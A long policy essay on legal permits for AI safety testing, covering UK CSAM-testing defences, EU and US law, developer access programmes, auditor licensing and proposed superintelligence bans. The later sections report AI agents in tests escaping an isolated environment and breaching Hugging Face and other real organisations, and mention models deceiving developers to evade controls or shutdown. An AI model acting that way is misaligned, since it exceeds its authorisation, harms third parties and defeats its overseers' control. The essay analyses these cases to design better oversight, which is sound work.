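Security researchers can often work without a permit, because a court can judge afterwards whether they acted in good faith. British law is much stricter about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes realistic images made by AI. A developer that asks its own image model for an illegal picture, to check that the model refuses, may commit a crime if the model produces one. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise in advance. It is the closest existing statute to a permit for AI safety testing, but it leaves nearly all the detail to ministers.

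### Why a failed safeguard can make the tester a criminal

Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, anyone who makes an indecent photograph of a child can go to prison for up to ten years. In 1994 Parliament extended the offence to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the law therefore covered realistic AI images decades before image models existed. Cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs come under a 2009 Act, which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) summarises as a ban on possessing images of children that are pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene.

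The older defences are poorly suited to AI testing. A person charged with possessing an indecent photograph can be acquitted by proving a "legitimate reason" for having it. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer said he had collected such images for academic research. The High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason. But it told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the defendant was a real researcher who had no alternative to possessing the material, which is close to a necessity test.

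The legitimate-reason defence doesn't apply to making an image, which is what a tester does by prompting a model. It wouldn't apply to copying one either, because English courts treat saving a copy as making a new image. The 1978 Act has a separate defence for making an image, but the accused must prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A child protection charity might succeed with this defence, but only after an arrest. A company checking its own product would be less likely to succeed, because a prosecutor could argue that it should have filtered its training data instead.

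According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

Developers can check indirectly by searching their training data for known abuse images, or by testing whether a filter blocks a suspicious prompt before it reaches the model. They can also check whether a model will draw naked adults and, separately, ordinary pictures of children, and assume that a model able to do both could combine them. That assumption is cautious, but it treats as a risk any general-purpose model that can draw both, and it doesn't show whether a safeguard against the combination works.

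More of these images are turning up. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, after finding just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

### A crime aimed at specialised models

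UK law already banned the images, but not the models that offenders used to make them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, describes offenders training ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The IWF found one web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

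Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating CSAM, or to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for that purpose. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. British companies can also commit the offence abroad, so a developer can't avoid it by moving the work to an overseas office.

Under the words "made or adapted", a general image model is not a CSAM generator merely because someone can misuse it to produce CSAM, and the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But a tester who retrains the model to find out how bad its output could get may well be adapting it. OpenAI used this kind of retraining on gpt-oss to find out what criminals could do with a downloadable model.

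The section has its own defences. One protects the intelligence agencies, and another protects Ofcom, the communications regulator, and anyone helping it with online safety. A broader defence is open to anyone who proves that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and they don't have to show that the act was necessary. A charity that held a suspicious model to help the police might therefore have a good defence without authorisation. But this defence would cover only possession of the model. If the charity ran the model and got illegal pictures, it would also need a defence under the older laws.

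Section 72 had not yet taken effect in late August 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets British ministers choose the starting date for England and Wales, while the devolved authorities decide when the equivalent offences begin in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Until the offences begin, testers face more legal risk from the images a model produces than from the model itself.

### What section 111 allows

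Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody by itself. Under it, the Secretary of State "may by regulations" provide defences for people authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". Ministers must write the regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them, and then authorise a particular tester.

The activities must take place in the course of testing technology, or in connection with it, and for one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material. For example, an IWF analyst might examine a model that offenders were trading on a forum. The second is to test whether the technology may be used to create such material, as a developer might do with an ordinary model before releasing it.

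"Prohibited material" means anything that could be the subject of an offence listed in section 112. Besides CSAM, the list covers extreme pornography, obscene publications, fake intimate images of adults and "paedophile manuals", which contain advice on abusing children. Since a manual is usually text, ministers could authorise tests of chatbots as well as image models. The list also includes the section 72 offence, so a CSAM generator is prohibited material. An authorised tester could therefore test whether offenders could use software for retraining models to build a generator.

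The regulations may let ministers:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, either in the regulations or case by case;
- vary, suspend or withdraw it;
- enforce the conditions, if necessary through a new criminal offence punishable by a fine;
- charge fees to recover their costs, which the memorandum expects to include monitoring.

The section lacks much of what other permit systems contain. It doesn't require ministers to ask whether a test is necessary, as Britain's embryo authority must before it licenses research. It sets no limit on the number of images, no deadline for deciding an application and no right of appeal. Nor does it require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers. The regulations or the conditions could add most of this, but a later government could remove it.

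Section 111 also leaves open what happens to the defence when a tester breaks a condition. Suppose one tester hands in a log two days late and another takes illegal images home on a laptop. If any breach removed the defence, both could face the same ten-year maximum sentence for making the images. Few organisations would volunteer on those terms. It would be better to fine the tester for the late log and leave the defence intact, while making secure storage a condition of the defence itself.

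The memorandum says that ministers can authorise people in the Home Office and other departments, which would be a self-issued permit like Japan's for whaling. The temptation to misuse it is much weaker here, because a department gains nothing from producing more illegal images than a test requires. Still, if ministers published nothing, outsiders could not find out how many images the government's testers had made or whether anyone had checked how the images were stored.

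### Who has permission so far

When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it suggested that AI developers and child protection charities such as the IWF would become authorised testers. It also promised to gather experts to design safeguards against leaks and to look after the people who would have to see the images. At that point the government had only proposed an amendment to a bill, and the amendment named no testers, so DIGIT, a technology news site, was premature in reporting that the government "has approved child safety charities and tech firms" to test models.

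As of November 2026, there is no public sign that ministers have made the regulations or authorised anyone. Nobody outside government knows what the conditions will be. A developer that tests its model for CSAM today can still rely only on the defences that existed before the Act.

In the memorandum, the government argued for leaving the detail to regulations because the list of testers will change, delay in authorising a new one could leave a gap in testing, and the conditions are likely to be technical. It added that AI is developing quickly and that the underlying crimes are serious enough to need detailed rules. Both Houses have to approve the regulations, partly because the regulations create a defence to child abuse offences. Parliament does not scrutinise individual authorisations, since the government regards them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

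These are good reasons for keeping names and technical standards out of an Act. They are weaker reasons for leaving out basic rules, such as whether a tester may keep the images or must show that an indirect check would not have been enough, because those matters won't change with the next model. Parliament settled comparable points about embryos in 1990, including the time limit and the necessity test, and left the approval of projects to the regulator. Both Houses will vote on the testing regulations but will not be able to amend them.

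The bill that MPs sent to the House of Lords let ministers authorise tests only for investigating CSAM generators. At the Lords committee stage, the government replaced that provision with the present one, which covers ordinary models and many more offences. The change made the power far more useful for safety testing, but it also removed a phrase that expressly allowed testers to retain information, which could cause trouble for anyone who keeps the output.

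### A charity tests an unreleased model

Suppose a developer asks a charity to test an image model before release. The charity's analyst tries several thousand prompts, and the model produces eight illegal pictures. The charity scores the results, retrains a copy of the model to see what an offender could do with it, and tells the developer what went wrong. It also wants to use the eight pictures to train software that detects similar ones.

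If the test took place now, the analyst could be guilty of making each picture. Even a prompt that the model refused might in theory count as an attempt. The charity could be guilty too if a research director approved the test knowing what it might produce. Mondaq's *Crime And Policing Act 2026* explains that, since 29 June 2026, an incorporated charity can be criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority.

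The table shows what a defence under section 111 could plausibly cover if ministers had made regulations and authorised the charity. No court has interpreted the section, and the regulations could make the defence narrower.

| What the charity does | Possible offence | Could a section 111 defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model until it produces an illegal picture | Making an indecent image | Yes |
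| Keeps the picture for a few days to score the test | Possessing an indecent image | Probably, as an act "in connection with" testing |
| Retrains a copy of the model on lawful pictures to find its worst output | Adapting a CSAM generator, once section 72 is in force | Probably, if the aim is to learn what the model may be used for |
| Sends the picture to the developer as proof | Distributing an indecent image | Possibly for the charity, but the developer would need its own defence |
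| Keeps the pictures to train a detector | Possessing and copying indecent images | Doubtful |
| Retrains the model to make fake nudes of adults | Making an intimate-image generator | Not under the August 2026 list |

The authorisation would also have to specify which people it covers. Section 111 refers to authorised "persons", and in law a person can be a company. But the analyst who types the prompt needs to know that her employer's authorisation protects her. A contractor who looks at the pictures and a cloud company that stores them would want to know the same. The safest arrangement is probably to run the model on the charity's own isolated computers. The charity could then describe the failures in writing without sending anyone a picture. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the illegal pictures would be created there, and the developer might need an authorisation as well.

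It is harder to judge whether a charity may keep the images a test produces. The charity can argue that storing them until a second analyst has reviewed them is connected with testing, because a test is worthless if nobody can check the score. Keeping them to test the repaired model later might also qualify, although the charity could usually repeat the prompts instead. A prosecutor could answer that the earlier clause mentioned retaining information and the final Act does not. But the government's memorandum describes the new clause as an expansion of the old power, so ministers probably didn't mean to take away permission to keep records.

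Training a detector is different because its purpose is to find illegal pictures, not to learn whether a particular model can make them. It may benefit the public more than the test would, but section 111 is about testing. The charity would have a better argument if it needed the detector to score thousands of outputs from the same model, since the detector would then be part of the test. If it wanted to supply the detector to social media companies, it would have to rely on a different provision, such as the crime-prevention defence in the 1978 Act.

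Section 111 allows defences "for persons who are authorised" to carry out testing, and it does not state that the defences must cover only testing. Ministers might use this to let authorised charities build detectors. But a court could well decide that ministers had exceeded a power Parliament gave them for testing, so it would be safer to amend the Act.

Sensible conditions would probably require the charity to name its staff, record every prompt, work offline and destroy the images by a fixed date. An inspector can check these things without knowing much about AI. The conditions should also forbid training on real abuse images unless ministers specifically approve it. The Act doesn't rule out such training, because possessing these images is one of the offences for which section 111 permits a defence.

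### The offence missing from the list

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of people. Making, adapting or supplying one carries up to three years in prison, and the offence took effect on 29 June 2026. It was added late in the bill's passage, after Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer, proposed an amendment at the Lords committee stage and the government brought forward its own version for the report stage in February 2026. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the offence applies to all such tools, whether or not the people in the images have consented.

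The August 2026 text of section 112 does not list this offence, so ministers can't provide a testing defence to it under that text. This may be because the government put forward the testing clauses in November 2025, three months before its amendment containing the section 99 ban. In its memorandum, the government asked for a power to amend the list by regulations in case Parliament created a new offence and "inadvertently" failed to add it. Another possible reason is that ministers thought the defences within section 99 were enough, though the CSAM generator offence has several of the same defences and is on the list.

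For most testers the omission doesn't matter. The section 99 offence doesn't cover possessing or using a tool, so someone who only prompts a finished model doesn't commit it. She may still commit the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force on 6 February 2026. That offence is on the list. A tester can also avoid it by using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, whereas nobody can consent to a test that produces CSAM.

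The omission affects testers who retrain a model to make fake nudes, or who supply the retrained version to somebody else. They would have to use one of section 99's own defences:

- that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone using the tool to make intimate images without consent;
- that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime;
- that they were assisting Ofcom with its online safety work.

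The intelligence agencies have a further defence. A careful laboratory could probably prove that it had taken reasonable steps if it kept the model offline, used only volunteers' photographs and deleted the model afterwards. In October 2026 the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, but it is non-statutory and would not bind a court.

The same Act's new pornography offences treat research differently again. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a ban, in force since 6 November, on possessing or publishing pornography that shows someone under 16 or an adult pretending to be under 16. The ban can cover AI images that appear to show real people. This offence was not on the August list either, but a person with a "legitimate reason" for having the image has a defence and needs no authorisation. A tester whose model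 produces a range of illegal images could therefore need authorisation for some of them and a legitimate reason for having others.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing power in November 2025 but said that testing must not be optional. It wants developers to have a legal duty to use the new defence, so that protection against CSAM becomes part of product design.

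The case for a duty is strong because a voluntary permit appeals mainly to developers who already care. A company that applies may have to pay a fee, accept inspections and risk a fine for breaking a condition. A company that never tests avoids all of this, and also avoids learning whether its model is unsafe. Section 99 gives some developers a reason to test for fake intimate images of adults, because a company accused of supplying a nudification tool would want proof that it had taken all reasonable steps, which is a defence. The CSAM generator offence has no such defence, so it doesn't create this incentive.

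But a duty on every developer would greatly increase the number of people making CSAM, and each of them would have files that could leak. Many small developers lack the staff to test safely, and the results can distress the people who look at them. Developers in other countries and people who publish models anonymously might ignore the duty. A better rule might require makers of widely used image models to have an authorised outside body test the models before release. This would keep illegal images in a few secure places, much as the chemical weapons treaty concentrates the most dangerous production. It would also need enough authorised testers to avoid a queue, and there is still no public evidence that anyone has been authorised.

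### Europe's exclusion and its limits

From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. The Act's research exclusions limit what it covers, so developers don't have to apply for permission. Article 2(8) excludes work before release, so the charity in the example could test the unreleased model without breaching the Act, as long as it didn't test in real-world conditions.

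Article 2(6), the exclusion for purely scientific work, would help less. It might cover a small model that a university built to study how CSAM detectors fail, but it would not cover a commercial image model, even one tested by a scientist, because the developer intends to sell it.

Article 2(8) refers to activity before release, so it does not clearly protect someone who tests a model that is already on the market. The tester could argue that the ban is aimed at people who offer or use a system to produce such images, not at people who check its safeguards. That seems sensible, but she would be relying on an interpretation. Tests after release are often the most useful to the public, because a developer may change its filters at any time and users find tricks that nobody tried before release.

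More seriously, neither exclusion affects criminal law. Article 2(8) itself requires testing to comply with other EU law. A 2011 directive requires member states to punish people who produce or possess child pornography, including realistic images of children who don't exist. The directive applies to acts committed "without right", and its preamble says that countries may therefore provide a defence for scientific and similar purposes. Germany, for example, exempts people who possess such material solely to carry out lawful professional duties. A developer with laboratories in several countries would have to check the law in each.

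The AI Act's exclusion is thus easier to use than the British defence but protects a tester from much less. It removes the risk of a regulatory fine, but national law still determines whether a tester could go to prison. The British defence could remove the risk of prison if ministers make the regulations.

### American testers have no permit to apply for

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who studies the law on AI-generated CSAM, has warned that American developers risk prosecution if they red-team their models for it. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. She has urged Congress to protect companies that red-team their models responsibly.

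US federal law bans the possession of child pornography, including computer-made images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child and altered images of an identifiable child. The maximum sentence is normally ten years, or 20 if the child is under 12. The law has no exemption for research. A person can escape conviction if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them, or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This suits someone who comes across a picture by accident, but a tester whose model produced an illegal image once in every 100 prompts would expect about ten from 1,000 prompts, well over the limit.

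The US Constitution protects some artificial images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that was not obscene and had involved no real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI images because the accused had kept them privately at home, and the government appealed. Neither ruling helps an AI company much. The company would keep the images in an office rather than a home, and its model might reproduce a real child's face from the training data, which the company would not know before generating the picture.

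Online services that discover apparent CSAM must report it to a national clearing house, and federal law gives them some protection when they do. That protection was written for companies that find other people's images, so a company that deliberately created the images could not safely rely on it. The Justice Department could announce that it won't prosecute careful testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022. This would be quicker than legislation, but it would not bind state prosecutors, and most states have their own laws against AI-generated CSAM.

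Federal prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge a well-known company over a safety test done in good faith. The company's lawyers may still refuse to approve the test, because a mistake could send an employee to prison. Nobody has measured how much testing this prevents.

Some research is possible without handling the images. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image models. They compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known CSAM, without looking at the pictures themselves, and a Canadian child protection charity confirmed the matches. The method works for images that investigators have already recorded, but it can't identify one that a model has just generated, because no database contains its fingerprint.

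## Dangerous-capability tests today: access granted by AI developers

Testing whether an AI model can break into a computer network or help to make a biological weapon usually requires permission from the company that built it. Britain and the United States have no general ban on such tests and no general permit for them. Testers break the law only if they violate some other rule, for example by attacking a stranger's network.

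How much permission a tester needs depends on whether and how the developer has released the model. Suppose a university security group wants to test whether a model can attack a practice network the group has built. If anyone can download the model, as with gpt-oss, the group can run it on its own computers, retrain it and publish the results without asking the developer. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the group can do only what its account allows, and the developer's filters may block its prompts. If the developer hasn't released the model yet, the group needs an invitation from the developer to test it.

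### OpenAI's terms for security professionals

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that relaxes some of its models' safeguards for vetted security professionals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later set out to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how access worked for GPT-5.5. Ordinary customers got the standard safeguards, while approved customers got a version that interfered less with defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware. A smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview model for penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

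The table applies the six questions for any research exemption to that description and to the contract that OpenAI asks organisations to accept.

| Question | What OpenAI's terms provide |
|---|---|
| Who grants permission? | OpenAI, after reviewing the application and checking the applicant's identity |
| For what purposes? | "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" |
| Within what limits? | Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not share or resell their access |
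| Does it cover a person or a project? | An organisation and its approved accounts, though applicants must describe the work they plan |
| Who inspects? | The terms name no outside inspector; customers must report suspected misuse, and OpenAI can demand more documents |
| What happens after a breach? | OpenAI can end access without a refund and take legal action |

These terms are better suited to a company using the model to defend its own systems than to a team measuring how dangerous the model is. The university group could probably qualify, since it owns the practice network and OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse allows research. But approval doesn't remove every safeguard, so the model might refuse some of the group's requests and appear less capable than it is. The programme also covers only cybersecurity, so a team studying biological risks would need a separate arrangement.

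The contract puts much of the financial risk on the customer. If somebody uses the group's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the university must cover the company's costs. The limits on liability in OpenAI's ordinary contract don't apply. A large security firm may be able to insure against this, but a university's lawyers could reasonably refuse to sign.

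OpenAI can also suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. It needs some power to suspend customers quickly, because one who turns out to be a criminal could do serious damage during a long hearing. But the clause is broad enough to let OpenAI cut off an honest tester whose findings threatened a product launch, and the contract provides no appeal.

### Government testers need an invitation too

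The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Parliament has not given the institute the power to demand access to a model. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

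In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models. Under the framework, some developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess cyber and national security risks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers may not feel entirely free to refuse, because a company that fears government interference with its next launch has a good reason to share the model when officials ask. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that by late July the White House had also restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks.

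Government testers have no product to sell, and they may know things about foreign hackers or weapons programmes that a company doesn't. But as long as access is voluntary, they have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. A developer unhappy with one report could give them less time with its next model, or a more restricted version of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine a model while staff are still training it, instead of in the last weeks before release, and could see how the company runs its own tests. The value of this access depends on whether the company can choose or dismiss the evaluators or edit their reports. A company can also withdraw its pledge, and is most likely to want to when an evaluator finds something serious.

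### When tests reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that can carry out a long series of actions on their own. The agents got out of a research environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Politico reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and that it involved two of the company's most advanced models.

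METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had approved the test but not the attack, and Hugging Face had no say in either.

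The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI, the tester, did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

A permit could have required OpenAI to have someone outside the test team try to get through the barriers before the agents started. It could also have required a person to watch the agents' network traffic during the test, with authority to stop them. Neither condition guarantees success, since 1,200 agents produce far more activity than one person can follow. But automatic alarms for any contact with the outside world would not have required anyone to read 70,000 messages.

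On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Here too, the testers relied on limits that failed. Checking the configuration before each test might have prevented the breaches. Routinely comparing the logs with the list of permitted targets should at least have revealed them sooner.

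In both cases, the companies had a genuine reason to test, as the virologists who altered bird flu did, and the danger came from poor containment rather than from a dishonest researcher hiding behind an exemption. American computer-intrusion offences generally require intent, so a developer whose agents enter someone else's systems by accident has probably committed no crime, although the victim may be able to sue.

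OpenAI forbids customers of Trusted Access for Cyber from testing systems without the owner's permission. OpenAI's own agents did this during a test that the company needed no outside approval to run.

### What Congress proposed after the Hugging Face attack

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Politico described the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require large AI companies to report incidents and to have the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those means, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would generally cover models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, from companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue.

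A working off-switch would be a sensible condition for any test with powerful agents. But it would have been of limited use to OpenAI between 13 and 20 July, because the company first had to realise that its agents were responsible.

An AI's attempts to hide its abilities or evade shutdown could trigger a shutdown order. Safety testers deliberately provoke such behaviour, so if the law treated it as an emergency when it occurred in a test, developers would have a reason to test less.

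A second bill introduced on the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with this problem directly. It would require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department, usually within 72 hours. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The bill's definition of deployment also excludes sharing a model mainly for evaluation, so a developer could give testers early access without first publishing the report that a release requires.

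These exclusions from the definitions are narrow and do not exempt accidents. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident even during a test, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only once the company had good reason to believe its agents were involved. The rule would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

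### Registering and licensing assessors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside assessors. The first requires the state to publish a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors must avoid financial ties that could affect their judgement and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

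Registration seems to involve giving the state information and paying a fee. The summary mentions no competence test, right of access to a company's models, or protection from lawsuits. Auditors will apparently have to negotiate access and protection with each developer, much as outside testers do now.

The second law, SB 813, sets requirements for "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor approved it on the same day as AB 1405. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework that begins on 1 January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described them as auditors that the state designates for their expertise.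 The law could help developers and the public identify competent assessors, but under a voluntary framework a developer can refuse an assessor access.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the bill requires large developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, to undergo independent audits, but doesn't create a system for licensing the auditors. California's AB 1405, by contrast, will regulate auditors without obliging developers to hire them. Virginia considered licensing auditors but ordered a study instead.

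### A federal right of access

The FRONTIER Act would combine the two. Its sponsors took it from a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which they published in June. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft would have required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation. The July bill would require this only of "very large" developers, which over three years have had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller but still substantial developers would need only a yearly audit by a competent third party, which would not need a licence.

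An official in the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. The official would have to revoke a licence if, for example, an organisation's methods became obsolete. At least every six months, each organisation would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before officials saw it.

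The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give licensed organisations the right to access the unredacted materials, records, staff and systems that they reasonably need. The yearly auditors would get a similar right. A very large developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. Developers could impose security rules, but a licensed organisation would have to describe in its report any significant limit on its access.

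It is less clear whether an assessor could insist on running dangerous-capability tests. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety plan, governance, risk monitoring and response to risks. An assessor might argue that it can't judge the safeguards without a version of the model that never refuses. The developer might answer that its own test results are enough. Officials could settle this in the regulations by making independent tests a minimum requirement.

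### Protection from the largest claims

The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over losses from a "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries that an organisation caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

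If a model escaped during a licensed organisation's test and caused $5 million of damage to another company's computers, that company could probably sue as usual, because the damage is far below the catastrophic threshold. If the same escape caused $2 billion of damage and injured nobody, the organisation would apparently be immune, even if it had been reckless. The clause was evidently meant for assessors who approve a model that later causes a disaster. Without some such protection, few insurers would cover them. But the clause is poorly suited to cases where an assessor's own test does the harm, and it removes one financial reason to contain the most dangerous tests properly.

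The immunity also has gaps for honest testers. It covers only civil claims, so it is no defence to a criminal charge, such as unauthorised access to a computer. It doesn't cover the unlicensed yearly auditors. A licensed organisation could hire specialist firms to do part of the work, and these firms may well run the riskiest tests. They would have to meet the same obligations, but the bill doesn't clearly give them the same immunity.

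Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who said that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The bill partly addresses this by letting developers set confidentiality rules. For the yearly audits, developers can also require auditors to read documents on the premises and ban copying. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, by contrast, told the Washington Examiner that the draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

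The bill had not had a committee hearing by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, hoped for one in November and a possible floor vote in December. Even if Congress passed the bill then, very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable organisation got its licence before they had to hire a licensed organisation, so the duty might not take effect until 2028.

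### Should developers decide who tests?

Developers have good reasons to control access. They know how they trained the model, can explain strange results and can supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They can also watch for misuse and stop it quickly. Few regulators could do all this today. Giving copies of the model to many outside testers would also create more places from which someone could steal it.

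But a developer also has a lot to lose from a bad result. If a test finds that a model can help build a weapon, the company may have to delay a product while its competitors release theirs. It can get a better result without falsifying anything by choosing testers who rarely find problems, giving them a week instead of a month, or letting them use only the version that refuses dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues warned that too little access makes testers miss dangerous abilities, and a company may restrict access solely because it worries about security.

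Developers also have some interest in getting accurate test results, not just reassuring ones, because releasing a model with a dangerous flaw could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. That interest is strongest for harms that people could trace back to the company. It is weaker for a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help, because investigators might never learn which model was involved.

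A developer that tests its own model is in effect issuing itself a permit, as Japan did for whaling. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own research environment, so vetting outsiders more carefully would not have prevented it.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce developers' control over who assesses them. The government would decide which organisations are competent, but each developer would still choose among them. An organisation that wanted to keep its client might hesitate to criticise. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check earlier findings. It would be safer for the department to assign assessors itself, perhaps in rotation, and have developers pay into a common fund. Developers would then have less influence over their assessors, though each new assessor would need time to learn the company's systems.

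Security rules may also require assessors to run every test on the developer's computers, where the developer can see the prompts and may later train its model to pass them. Keeping some tests secret would help, but the assessor would then need its own secure computers and a copy of the model, which brings back the risk of theft. For the most dangerous models, it may be better to test on the developer's premises, under an agreement that the developer won't read the assessor's prompts or train on them, and to keep logs that would reveal a breach.

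The bill's assessment rules would not require approval before a particular test begins. Assessors would review the risks of a developer's internal use of its models, so a careful assessor might ask how the company isolates its agents, but perhaps only after months of testing. A permit for the riskiest tests could require proof that the agents are isolated, a list of permitted targets, continuous monitoring, a way to stop the agents, and prompt notice to anyone they harm. The permit requirement should apply to the developer's own staff as well as to outsiders.

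## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the research they would allow

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of mental work. By most definitions, no such system exists, so nobody yet needs an exemption to test one. But the proposals would also restrict some of the training, research or equipment that could lead to superintelligence, and safety researchers use many of the same methods and equipment.

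In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

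### A test that takes about ten hours

Suppose a safety institute wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. The model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It refuses to help hackers, so the institute retrains a copy on one billion tokens (pieces of words) of hacking exercises with worked solutions. OpenAI used this kind of elicitation on gpt-oss.

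Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, for each parameter and each token. Two of the six run the text through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. The test therefore takes about:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

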